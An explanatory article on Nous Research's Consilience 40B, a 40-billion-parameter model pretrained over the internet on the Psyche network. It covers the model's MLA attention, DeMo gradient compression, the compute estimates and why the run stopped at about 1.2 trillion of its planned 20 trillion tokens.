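# Consilience 40B: the plan, the training run and the results

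## What was Consilience 40B meant to be?

Consilience 40B is a large language model that Nous Research, an American developer of open-source AI models, began to train in May 2025. It has about 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Nous planned to train it on roughly 20 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The training would run over the internet on machines in separate places, through Psyche, a network the company had built for this purpose. Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 413*, a newsletter on AI research, that if the run succeeded, it would produce the largest publicly disclosed model trained in this distributed way. The run fell far short of the planned number of tokens. The copy of the model that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) later tested in *Covenant-72B* had been trained on about 1.2 trillion.

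The 20 trillion tokens were for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage in almost any style but hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions. During pretraining, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at one moment, so that they can resume after a failure or publish the model before training ends. Nous had become known for its work on the stage after pretraining. Its Hermes models, which had more than 50 million downloads according to Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, start from base models that other companies have pretrained. With Consilience, Nous set out to pretrain a large base model of its own.

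### Why pretraining usually stays in one data centre

A large pretraining run spreads its text over many GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. At each step, every GPU processes its share and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and amount of change to each parameter that would have improved the model's predictions. The GPUs then pool their gradients, apply the same update and start the next step together. Lidin and colleagues say the industry uses costly clusters, with thousands of chips on very fast connections, because of this exchange at every step.

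One full gradient for a 40-billion-parameter model takes up 80 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Sending it takes more than ten minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection, compared with under two seconds over a 400-gigabit link inside an AI data centre, and a training run repeats this over many thousands of steps. To get around this, Nous used DisTrO, a family of training methods in which each machine sends only a small compressed part of its update.

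Nous Research gave a political reason and an economic one for this approach. The political reason was that the development of superintelligence "cannot be left solely in the hands of a few corporations and oligarchs". The economic reason was that data centres around the world hold idle GPUs, and the number grows as the largest buyers move on to newer chips. Nous thought the owners would rent these out cheaply if they could take them back at short notice for better-paying work.

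A program on Solana, a public blockchain, keeps the list of participants and the state of each run, so no company's server has to. Karan Malhotra, a founder of Nous, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that much of the research team had opposed adding a blockchain until a recent breakthrough in decentralised training.

Nous wanted Psyche to become permissionless (open to anyone), but the network began with a whitelist of approved providers. *Democratizing AI*, the Nous Research post that set out Psyche's design and the plan for Consilience, described finding a practical way to verify participants' work as an open problem. This is probably one reason for the whitelist, which postpones the problem by admitting only providers Nous already trusts. The first run could therefore show whether training works over ordinary connections, but not whether it works with untrusted participants.

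### From a test run to the launch

Before Consilience, in 2024, Nous used the Psyche code to train a 15-billion-parameter language model on hardware from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster. Nous Research reported that the run passed 11,000 steps, that training sped up as data centres added machines during the run, and that failures of individual machines did not affect it. These results concern the network, and the announcement gives no test scores for the model. The machines also belonged to professional cloud companies, whereas Nous had in mind a pool of spare GPUs.

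Nous announced Psyche in January 2025. The next traces of the project are two sets of starting weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where the Psyche Foundation, a non-profit, publishes the network's models. Starting weights are the values of a model's parameters before training, and every machine in a run must begin with the same ones. The set for a small 3-billion-parameter Consilience was last changed on 9 March, and the set for the 40-billion-parameter model on 30 April, though both may have been uploaded earlier.

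The Psyche testnet, a trial version of the network, launched no later than 14 May, and most likely on that day. The automated digest AI News (2025) reported in its issue for 13 and 14 May that the testnet was live and that its first job was to pretrain a 40-billion-parameter model. Newslit Daily's *Psyche's AI Revolution, Coinbase Leak Chaos, Bing API Axed* carried a summary of the architecture post on the morning of 15 May. People without approved hardware could take part by contributing USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, towards the cost of computing.

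### Forty billion parameters, twenty trillion tokens

Nous Research chose the size so that the model would be small enough to train on a single HGX or DGX, Nvidia's eight-GPU servers, and to run on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020.

The second claim depends on how much memory each parameter takes. Models usually come out of training with 16 bits per parameter, which for 40 billion parameters makes 80 gigabytes. The 3090 has 24. Developers can round the parameters to fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy, and at 4 bits the sum is

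40 × 10⁹ parameters × 4 bits = 160 × 10⁹ bits = 20 gigabytes.

That fits, leaving about 4 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. At 5 bits it would not fit. Nous didn't specify a precision in the post, but its claim holds only at around 4 bits.

Training takes much more memory, because the machine must also store the gradients and the training method's running averages. At a typical 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, a 40-billion-parameter model needs 480 to 640 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte H100 GPUs has 640, so the fit is close. The size mattered for Psyche because a provider with one such server could join the run without splitting the model across several machines.

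One server could hold the model, but it could not have finished the job. The usual unit for training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the usual estimate is six FLOP per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and about four to compute the gradient. For the Consilience plan this gives

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ such operations a second, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, a single eight-GPU server would need nearly 48 years. Nous would have needed about 48 servers, or roughly 380 GPUs, running without interruption to finish within a year.

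The same formula shows how ambitious the plan was. The table lists the results for three models that Lidin and colleagues compare and for Trinity Large, a recent open model from the American company Arcee AI. The figures for Trinity Large come from Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all-in on open models*. It uses only 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and only those count towards the compute.

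| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Trinity Large | Data centre | 13 billion active | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Consilience 40B, as planned | Internet | 40 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |

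The obvious precedent in May 2025 was INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect had trained on up to 14 servers with eight GPUs each. Nous proposed to use 80 times as much compute. Even Covenant-72B, which came out almost a year later, used a tenth of the compute Nous had planned. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes training over the internet as far behind centralised training in practice. A completed Consilience would have closed much of that gap in one run.

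The plan was ambitious mainly in its amount of training data. It called for 500 tokens per parameter, compared with about 29 for LLaMA-2-70B and 15 for Covenant-72B. A developer who only wants the best model for a given training budget would normally choose more parameters and less text. Training a smaller model for longer makes sense when many people will run it, because it needs less memory and compute each time it is used. This is consistent with the goal of fitting the model on a 3090.

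Nous did not give a finishing date or the number of machines in the architecture post. Clark considered the number of machines the main open question. He thought Consilience would be an interesting technical demonstration with little effect on who controls computing power if about four clusters did the work, but "very meaningful" if twenty did.

### The training text

Nous Research listed three public datasets for training. FineWeb supplied 14 trillion tokens, and FineWeb-2, without some of its less common languages, supplied another 4 trillion. The Stack v2 supplied about 0.2 trillion tokens, which Nous repeated to make 1 trillion.

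FineWeb is a dataset of English web text that Hugging Face built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The company extracted the text of each page, kept the pages that a language classifier marked as English, discarded those that failed simple quality tests (for example, by repeating too many lines) and removed near-duplicates. FineWeb-2 extends the method to more than a thousand other languages, with filters adjusted to each. The Stack v2 is a dataset of computer code that the BigCode project drew from Software Heritage, an archive of public code, leaving out duplicates and files whose licences restrict reuse.

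The three amounts add up to 19 trillion tokens, one trillion short of the planned total. Nous did not explain the difference. It may come from rounding, or the run may have been meant to start a second pass through the data near its end. FineWeb makes up about 74% of the 19 trillion, FineWeb-2 about 21% and The Stack v2 about 5%. The model was to see each file of code about five times and most other text once. Without that repetition, code would have been only 1% of the mix.

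Nous said it chose this data because it wanted a true base model, "representative of the entirety of the creative output of humanity", rather than one built by "benchmaxxing", slang for tuning a model to score well on standard tests. It passed over more specialised datasets because it thought they were meant to raise those scores.

Taken literally, the description does not fit the data. About 95% of the mix is web text, with no separate collection of books or scholarly papers, and about three quarters of it is in English. Nous also changed the mix by dropping some languages and multiplying the code by five. The description works better as an account of what the company left out. *The Next Phase of Psyche*, in which Nous Research turned to other models, lists new ingredients that include FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, and a mathematics dataset. Consilience was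 meant to do without such selection and use the web largely as the general filters had left it.

### A raw model first, an annealed one later

The same preference shaped the end of the run. Many developers finish pretraining with annealing, a short last stage on selected data during which the learning rate, the size of each update, falls towards zero. For Covenant-72B, for example, Lidin and colleagues used about 14 billion of the 1.1 trillion training tokens, little more than 1%, for this stage. About 27% of the annealing data was instructions, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code and 13% mathematics. The remaining quarter was ordinary web text, included to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned. A model annealed in this way still counts as a base model, but it has already had some practice at the tasks that users and test-writers will set.

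Nous Research decided to train Consilience without an annealing phase. It accepted that annealing makes base models more usable and more accurate on benchmarks, but objected that the process "may potentially constrain creativity and interesting behaviors". According to Interconnects, Arcee AI similarly releases what it calls true base models, trained without instruction data or learning-rate annealing.

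The objection to annealing is plausible. A last stage full of instructions and worked problems pulls a model towards one register, and someone who wants to study or build on the full range of human writing may prefer a model without that stage. But Nous offered no experiment to support the objection and worded it tentatively. The company promised to release the raw base model first and an annealed version afterwards for people who wanted something easier to use. Since the two models would have been identical up to the last stage, anyone could have compared them to measure how much annealing reduces creativity.

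## How do the model's architecture and its training over the internet work?

Consilience is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Nous took the attention mechanism from DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, and combined it with ordinary feed-forward networks.

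### Attention and the memory it needs

Attention computes three vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one and takes the weighted sum of the values:

output for token t = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(qₜ · kⱼ / √d) vⱼ, for all j up to t.

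Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. If the current token is "it", the noun that "it" refers to may get a large weight. Each layer runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel. In ordinary attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values.

A model writes one token at a time, and the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as it writes. The software therefore stores them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text. In a layer with 128 heads of size 128, as in DeepSeek-V3, ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token.

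Grouped-query attention (GQA), which Meta's Llama models use, shrinks the cache by letting several query heads share one key and one value. With 8 key-value heads of size 128, a common choice, the cache holds 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token in each layer.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the keys and values instead. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the equations. In slightly simplified notation, with h for a token's vector of 7,168 numbers, a layer works as follows:

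1. It multiplies h by a matrix to get a much shorter latent vector, c = Dh, with 512 numbers.
2. It computes a small key of 64 numbers, r = RoPE(Rh), to record the token's position. RoPE, or rotary positional embedding, rotates a vector by an angle that depends on the position, so that the score of two tokens reflects the distance between them.
3. It stores c and r in the cache.
4. For each head i, it rebuilds a key and a value from the latent vector. The value is Vᵢc, and the key is Uᵢc with r joined to its end.

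The attention formula then applies as before. All 128 heads share c and r, so the cache holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token per layer.

Nous's architecture post doesn't give the dimensions of Consilience's attention, so the comparison below uses DeepSeek-V3's, with 61 layers and two bytes per number. The last column assumes 4 gigabytes of free memory, roughly what would remain on an RTX 3090 after loading a 4-bit version of Consilience.

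| Form of attention | Numbers per token per layer | Memory per token, all layers | Tokens in 4 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 128 heads | 32,768 | 4.0 MB | 1,000 |
| GQA, 8 key-value heads | 2,048 | 250 KB | 16,000 |
| MLA | 576 | 70 KB | 57,000 |

The model can avoid rebuilding every key and value at each step, which would be slow. Multiplying a query q with a rebuilt key Uc gives the same score as multiplying Uᵀq with c, so the software can fold U into the query matrix and work directly on the stored latent vectors. *LIMINAL* (2025), an analysis of how fast hardware can run language models, notes that the same trick works for the values, through the output matrix. The trick would fail for the keys if RoPE rotated them after they were rebuilt, because a different rotation for each position would then sit between q and U. The model therefore keeps the positional key separate.

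The smaller cache also makes models faster. In one set of tests at 16-bit precision in *MLAfication* (2026), models converted from GQA to MLA with a latent vector of 512 numbers produced 3% to 55% more tokens per second. These gains help people who use a finished model. Pretraining processes whole passages at once and needs no KV cache, so MLA did not make training over the internet easier.

### What Nous claimed for MLA

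Nous also chose MLA for its quality. It wrote that recent research had shown MLA to be "strictly more expressive" than GQA, because MLA can represent any GQA layer and the reverse is not true. That research was almost certainly *TransMLA* (Meng, Yao and Zhang, 2025), which a post on Nous's forum, *Psyche's Next Training Run*, cites for the same phrase.

The proof starts from the fact that GQA in effect copies each key. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, has 40 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so each key serves five queries. Copying the columns of the matrix that produces the keys has the same effect. The enlarged matrix outputs 40 × 128 = 5,120 numbers, of which at most 1,024 are independent, so it can be split into one matrix that compresses the input to 1,024 numbers and another that expands these to 5,120. This is the form MLA uses. Its cache holds 1,024 numbers for the keys and another 1,024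 for the values, the same as GQA's. But the expanding matrix doesn't have to contain copies, so it can give all 40 heads different keys, which GQA cannot do.

The argument holds under certain conditions, which Nous left out. The theorem compares MLA and GQA at equal cache size, but DeepSeek's cache is much smaller than that of a typical GQA model. A latent vector of 512 numbers cannot reproduce the 2,048 independent numbers that a GQA layer with 8 key-value heads may hold. A fair comparison would use GQA with two key-value heads, which stores 512 numbers. A developer can use MLA to save memory or to guarantee at least the expressiveness of a given GQA model, but the theorem doesn't show that MLA can do both at once.

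Meng and colleagues also simplified MLA for the proof, so their theorem does not cover the architecture that Nous said it used. They left out RoPE and gave the keys and the values separate latent vectors, whereas DeepSeek's version uses one for both. Omitting RoPE matters because in GQA every key head carries its own positional information, while in DeepSeek's MLA all heads share the same 64 numbers for it. *Compressed Convolutional Attention* (2025), which proposes a competing design, counts this sharing as a loss of expressiveness.

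Greater expressiveness does not necessarily produce a better model either. Meng and colleagues converted two Qwen models to MLA and fine-tuned them alongside the originals, and the converted models scored higher, especially in mathematics and code. In a control experiment, they added the same capacity but did not use their usual matrix factorisation to set its starting values. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose only from 81.96% to 82.11%. Most of the gain seems to have come from the starting values, so we can infer little from it about a model trained from scratch.

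Nous also claimed that MLA makes the query, key and value matrices smaller, leaving room for more or wider layers. This is true compared with ordinary attention, but doubtful compared with the GQA models Nous had in mind. At DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, these matrices have about 70 million parameters per layer with MLA, against 352 million for ordinary attention with the same heads. GQA would need 132 million with 128 query heads, but a Llama-style model of the same width would normally have only 56 query heads, which reduces the figure to 66 million.

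Nous also described MLA as "a hierarchy of attention mechanisms" that work at different levels of abstraction. DeepSeek's definition contains no such hierarchy. Each layer performs one attention computation, on keys and values rebuilt from one compressed vector. Successive layers may well represent more abstract features, but this is equally true of a model with GQA.

### A dense model

Consilience is a dense model, which means that it uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, is a mixture of experts and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for a given token. In 58 of its 61 layers, 257 small networks, called experts, replace the single feed-forward network. One expert processes every token, and a routing step selects 8 of the other 256 for each token.

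The two models therefore need similar amounts of arithmetic per token, but DeepSeek-V3 has almost 17 times as many parameters to store. A dense design was much easier to train on Psyche because one eight-GPU server could hold the whole of Consilience. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers and sent tokens between them over fast links. Sending tokens between cities in this way would be very slow. Nous did not explain why it chose a dense design, but hardware is the most likely reason. The drawback is that a dense model can store less knowledge than a mixture of experts that uses the same amount of arithmetic.

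### The bandwidth problem

A dense model of this size still has a very large gradient. At 32 bits per number, 40 billion numbers make 160 gigabytes. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second, which gives

(40 × 10⁹ × 32 bits) / (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 21,000 seconds,

or about six hours to send one gradient once. With batches as large as DeepSeek-V3's, about 63 million tokens per step, 20 trillion tokens take some 317,000 steps. Sending the gradients would take more than 200 years. Owners of eight-GPU servers usually have better connections, but even at one gigabit per second and 16 bits per number the transfers would add up to more than six years.

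The two main ways to reduce communication between machines are to communicate less often and to send less data each time. Prime Intellect relied mainly on the first for INTELLECT-1, training each node (one participant's machine or group of GPUs) separately for 100 steps between exchanges. Nous chose the second, so its nodes still communicate at every step.

### How DeMo compresses an update

DisTrO, the family of methods that Psyche uses, grew out of DeMo, short for decoupled momentum optimization. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, describe the algorithm. It builds on momentum, a running total of past gradients in which older ones gradually fade. Most training methods use something of this kind to smooth out the noise in single batches of text. Normally all nodes pool their gradients and so have the same momentum. In DeMo, each node keeps its own, and a step runs like this:

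1. Each node computes a gradient G on its share of the text and adds it to its own momentum: M ← βM + G. Peng and colleagues set β, which controls how fast old gradients fade, to 0.999.
2. The node cuts the momentum of each parameter matrix into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers. It applies the discrete cosine transform to each block, which rewrites the 4,096 numbers as the strengths of 4,096 fixed wave patterns. The JPEG image format uses the same transform.
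3. From each block, it selects the k strongest components and sends their values and positions to the other nodes.
4. It converts the selected components back into ordinary numbers and subtracts them from its momentum. Whatever it did not send stays there.
5. Every node combines the components it has received from all the others with its own and applies the inverse transform. All nodes now have the same approximate momentum.
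6. Every node moves each parameter by a fixed small amount in the direction that the sign of this shared momentum indicates.

The fourth step keeps small components from being lost. If successive gradients point in the same direction, a component too small to send will grow in the node's momentum until it ranks among the largest. Without any subtraction, the nodes repeatedly sent nearly the same components, and training went worse. Subtracting only a fifth of what they sent worked better than subtracting all of it.

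The transform matters because it spreads each transmitted number over a whole block. If nodes simply sent the largest entries of the momentum, each step would change a few parameters a lot and leave most unchanged, which Peng and colleagues found gave worse results. Random patterns worked slightly better than cosine waves but took longer to compute. Unlike JPEG, which always cuts high frequencies most, DeMo keeps the strongest components whatever their frequency, so it doesn't bias training towards one part of the spectrum.

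With k = 8, each node sends 8 of every 4,096 numbers, a reduction by a factor of 512. The real saving is smaller because the node must also send their positions. In experiments on a model with about one billion parameters, each GPU sent 27.6 megabytes per step, 88 times less than the 2,417 megabytes for standard training. These figures imply about 12 bytes per component sent. At the same settings, a 40-billion-parameter model would need 0.94 gigabytes per step. Sending that once at 60 megabits per second would take about two minutes, compared with six hours without compression.

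### What Psyche added

Nous made two changes for Psyche. The first was to overlap communication with computation. In plain DeMo, the GPUs wait at every step until the components from all other nodes have arrived. On Psyche, they start the next step immediately and apply the update one step late. A node working on step 3, for example, has the updates from steps 0 and 1 but not yet the one from step 2. Training runs on slightly outdated parameters, but the GPUs don't sit idle if computing a step takes longer than exchanging the components.

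Nous Research expected this condition to become easier to meet in larger models because the messages would grow more slowly than the number of parameters. The DeMo experiments don't support this. The larger model had 3.7 times the parameters of the smaller one and sent 3.7 times as much data at every value of k. Nous's expectation therefore holds only if larger models use a smaller k, or larger batches that give each node more to compute between exchanges. Overlap can still work at about Consilience's size. Nous reports that when it later post-trained the 36-billion-parameter Hermes 4.3 on 24 Psyche nodes, communication overlapped entirely with training.

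The second change was to send only the sign and position of each selected component. Nous said this made the messages more than three times smaller and that the magnitudes carried practically no useful information, but it gave no measurements in the post. The idea is plausible, since the selected components are all large and the last step of DeMo discards magnitudes anyway.

Nous Research claimed savings of 1,000 to 10,000 times when it announced Psyche. DeMo alone reached about 700 times at k = 1, its most extreme setting. A further factor of three brings this to about 2,100 times, which is in the lower part of Nous's range.

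These figures count what a node uploads if it sends its message once, but it must also download a message from every other node. In the example with k = 8 and a threefold saving from signs, a node in a network of 24 would send 0.31 gigabytes and receive about 7.2. Without a central server, the nodes must also upload every copy that other nodes download, so the average upload per node grows as fast as the download. Downloading 7.2 gigabytes takes about a minute at one gigabit per second and 16 minutes at 60 megabits per second.

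Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed DeMo mainly for a few distant computing centres, each using standard methods internally and acting as one large worker. They tested it on models of 300 million and one billion parameters, so Consilience was more than thirty times the size of the larger one. Whether the compression lowers the model's quality is a separate question, and it affects how to interpret the checkpoints' test scores.

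### One epoch on Psyche

Psyche divides a run into epochs, which are blocks of, for example, 500 steps, so that providers can join and leave at fixed points. Elsewhere in machine learning, an epoch usually means one pass through the training data. The coordinator, a program on the Solana blockchain, moves the run from one phase to the next.

The coordinator first waits until enough nodes have joined. In the warmup phase, new nodes download the current model, either from Hugging Face or in pieces from other nodes. Then, at each training step, the coordinator supplies a random number that determines which text each node processes. The nodes compute their updates and exchange them directly, because the updates are far too large for the blockchain.

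After each step, a few nodes that the coordinator has picked at random act as witnesses. They report which results have arrived using a Bloom filter, a compact record with a small chance of wrongly showing an item as present. If a node crashes, the others notice the missing data and notify the coordinator, which removes the node. Other nodes later process its share of the text. At the end of the epoch, or earlier if too few nodes remain, some nodes save a checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

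### Who controlled the run

In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research wrote that the Solana contracts coordinate runs "with no human intermediary". That fairly describes the steps within an epoch. The hardware could also have different owners and locations, and no central server had to collect the updates.

Consilience's hardware and day-to-day coordination were decentralised, but control over the project and its membership remained central. Nous Research chose the architecture, the data and the length of the run, and had planned to screen the whitelisted providers centrally. The contract could assign work and remove a machine that stopped responding, but people had decided beforehand which machines could take part.

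### Why nodes could not check each other's work

A permissionless network would need to detect participants who send false results, whether to collect rewards without doing the work or to damage the model. The witnesses' Bloom filters show that a result arrived, but not whether it is correct. Nous Research proposed having a second node repeat some of the work and comparing the results. This takes computing power away from training, and the comparison is difficult because two honest nodes will not get identical results.

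One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums. Even two GPUs of the same type may produce different results, and the differences build up over billions of operations. Another cause is that nodes using DisTrO never exchange their full updates, so their copies of the model differ slightly and they may select different components. The selection also depends on the momentum each node has built up from its own share of the text, so a checker with the same text but a different momentum could select different components even if neither node cheated.

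Nous therefore looked for the normal range of disagreement between results and proposed three ways to measure it. The Jaccard index measures how much two sets of components overlap, but a cheat could keep the same components and change their order. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences in value, but Nous thought an attacker might make changes that cancel out. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two results differ, but can miss some rearrangements. Nous hoped a result that passed all three would be hard to fake.

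Nous still had to decide how much disagreement to allow. A strict limit would reject honest nodes, and a loose one would let an attacker push the model slightly in a chosen direction at each of many thousands of steps. Nous said that only experiments could show how far an attacker could get.

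## How far did the run get?

The last known checkpoint of Consilience dates from 14 August 2025, three months after the launch. By then the model had processed about 1.2 trillion of the planned 20 trillion tokens, or 6%. Nous moved on to other projects that autumn, and there is no sign that it resumed the run.

### The public checkpoints

At the end of an epoch, some Psyche nodes upload the model to Hugging Face, so the repositories there are the best public record of the run. In late 2025, the Psyche Foundation listed four repositories for the 40-billion-parameter model.

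| Repository | Last update in 2025 | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| consilience-v1-40b-init | 30 April | Starting weights |
| consilience-40b-J4iA6BRm | 15 May | Checkpoint |
| consilience-40b-CqX3FUm4 | 1 August | Checkpoint |
| consilience-40b-7Y9v38s5 | 14 August | Checkpoint tested by Lidin and colleagues |

The last three could be successive stretches of one run, restarts after a problem or separate attempts. Their names look like random identifiers, and the dates show only when someone last changed the files. Nous did not explain the sequence when it announced its change of plan. Its forum has a category called *Psyche Network Training Runs*, but the only thread there about a run is from March 2025, two months before the launch. Lidin and colleagues describe the August repository as the checkpoint "from the first run". They may have known of a second Consilience run, or meant only that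 Consilience was the first run on Psyche.

None of these sources gives the number of nodes either, so Clark's question about how many clusters would do the work remains open.

### Tokens, compute and pace

With 1.2 trillion tokens, the usual estimate of training compute is

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (1.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP,

compared with 4.8 × 10²⁴ for the full plan. The model had seen 30 tokens per parameter, about the same ratio as LLaMA-2-70B. A common rule of thumb puts the best use of a fixed training budget at around 20. Consilience had therefore passed the point at which a developer interested only in training efficiency might stop. What it missed was the long extra training that was supposed to make it unusually capable for its size.

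If Nous mixed the data evenly throughout, the model had been trained on about 880 billion tokens of FineWeb, 250 billion of FineWeb-2 and 60 billion of code. The code would amount to less than a third of one pass through The Stack v2, while the plan called for five passes.

The figure of 1.2 trillion tokens comes from Lidin and colleagues, and it is hard to reconcile with an estimate from Epoch AI. Epoch AI put the three largest internet pretraining runs, INTELLECT-1, Consilience and an 8-billion-parameter model from the start-up Pluralis Research, in a range from 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. INTELLECT-1 is at the bottom. The Pluralis model would have needed 12.5 trillion tokens to reach the top, so the top figure is probably for Consilience. That would imply 2.5 trillion tokens, which is twice the reported number but still only an eighth of the plan. Epoch AI may have rounded up, or it may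 have counted training that the tested checkpoint does not include.

The pace is harder to establish. A rough estimate assumes that the nodes processed all 1.2 trillion tokens between 15 May and 14 August, a period of 91 days:

(1.2 × 10¹² tokens) / (91 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 150,000 tokens per second.

At this rate, 20 trillion tokens would have taken a little over four years, until the summer of 2029. If the run had long pauses, the nodes must have worked faster than this average between them. Training may also have started or stopped some days before or after the upload dates, but an error of two or three weeks would still leave a run of several years.

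By the same estimate, processing 150,000 tokens per second takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. About 92 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do this, which is between 11 and 12 eight-GPU servers. This is an average, and the number of participants may have been different, since one provider may have supplied several servers and some may have been present only part of the time. Nous therefore seems to have had about as much computing power as Prime Intellect had for INTELLECT-1, though its job was 80 times as large.

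These estimates would be far off if the August checkpoint came from a fresh start after 1 August, when the previous repository last changed. Processing 1.2 trillion tokens in 13 days would have taken about 640 H100s, nearly six times INTELLECT-1's peak. That seems unlikely for a trial network with approved providers, so the checkpoint probably includes training from well before August.

### From "provability" to "performance"

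Nous announced its change of plan in *The Next Phase of Psyche*. The post is undated but most likely from around early October 2025. It lists FinePDFs, a dataset that Hugging Face released in September 2025, and the *Updates & Announcements* page on the Nous Research forum has an entry called "Psyche - Future Directions" dated 9 October 2025.

In it, Nous Research wrote about Consilience in the past tense, saying the run had verified that Psyche could train models over ordinary internet connections "at significant parameter and dataset sizes". The company called this a milestone for "provability" and said it was now "moving from provability to performance".

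Nous did not mention the target of 20 trillion tokens or say why it had stopped so far short. It did write that, more than anything, it wanted to produce "high quality intelligence", which suggests that the model's quality was one reason. The slow pace was probably another, because the company's first base model would not have been finished until 2029 and would have been long out of date by then.

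The annealed version Nous promised does not appear in the Psyche Foundation's list from late 2025, so nobody can compare the two models to test Nous's objection to annealing.

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues called Consilience an "ongoing" run, but this is weak evidence that training had resumed. They tested the checkpoint from the previous August, and their only reference for the run is its Hugging Face page, so they were probably repeating the original plan.

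### The small data experiments

Nous then turned to ablations, which are experiments that change one ingredient of a training run and compare the result with a control model. It wanted to find a better mix of data for future base models. Small models suit this purpose because a model with 4 billion parameters needs a tenth of the compute per token that Consilience did.

The Psyche Foundation published a set of starting weights for these experiments, named consilience-dm-init, and six models trained on different mixes. "dm" probably stands for data mix, and the names of the models indicate what went into each:

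- FineWeb-Edu alone
- DCLM-Baseline alone, a set of web pages that a classifier picked for their resemblance to instructions and simple explanations
- FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline together
- the same two with FinePDFs, which consists of text from PDF documents
- the same two with code
- the same two with code and mathematics

This design lets Nous judge one source at a time. The last two models, for example, differ only in the mathematics, so if they trained for the same length of time, a gap between their scores would show its effect. All six repositories had changed within the two weeks before the list was made, which fits Nous's statement that it would train several models in parallel.

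The experiments also reversed the approach to data that Nous had taken with Consilience. Nous had rejected specialised datasets in May, but was now looking for the best mix of educational pages, code and mathematics. It may have concluded that general web text was not good enough, or it may have wanted to test the question properly before committing to another large run. It had published no such comparison before choosing the data for Consilience.

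Nous Research said the experiments would produce the recipe for its future foundation models. No base model built with that recipe is known to exist.

### What became of Psyche

The other half of the new plan was post-training, for which Nous had extended the Psyche software. Nous chose Seed-OSS-36B for this, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, because it was small enough to run locally and already better than the Llama models at reasoning and using tools. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* presents the resulting release as the company's first production model post-trained entirely on Psyche.

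The network stayed in use after Consilience, but for post-training, which uses far less text than pretraining. Nous was again building on another company's base model, a dependence that Consilience was supposed to end.

A year later, Nous still depended on other companies' base models. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes how the company made the model by post-training Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B "to reinforce Western values on a Chinese-trained model". If Nous had had a competitive base model of its own, it could have chosen the training data from the start.

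By then, Nous's main product was an agent, also called Hermes, which it released in February 2026. An agent is a program that uses language models to carry out tasks for its user. According to *Nous Research raises $90M to take its Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026), the company raised the $90 million in October to build a business version, at a reported valuation of $1.5 billion. Users can choose which models the agent runs, so Nous can sell it without training a large model. The article does not mention Psyche. Nous may not have abandoned the network, but pretraining over the internet no longer seems central to its business.

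### Was it the largest run of its kind?

Nous Research claimed that Consilience was "the largest distributed pre-training run ever" in both parameters and amount of data. This was true of runs over the internet when Nous wrote it. Consilience had four times the parameters of INTELLECT-1 but was trained on only 20% more tokens. Nous had made a similar claim at the launch, when it expected to train on 20 times as many tokens as INTELLECT-1.

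The claim depends on what "distributed" means. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses the word for training across distant data centres under one coordinator, and "decentralised" for training without a central coordinator on computers that a community contributes. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Both companies work on a far larger scale than Nous, so Consilience held no record for distributed training in this sense. It also doesn't fit the definition of "decentralised" well, because Nous approved the participants.

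Covenant-72B took the records for parameter count and compute in March 2026, but it trained on slightly fewer tokens than Consilience, so Lidin and colleagues claim only those two records.

### Distance from the frontier

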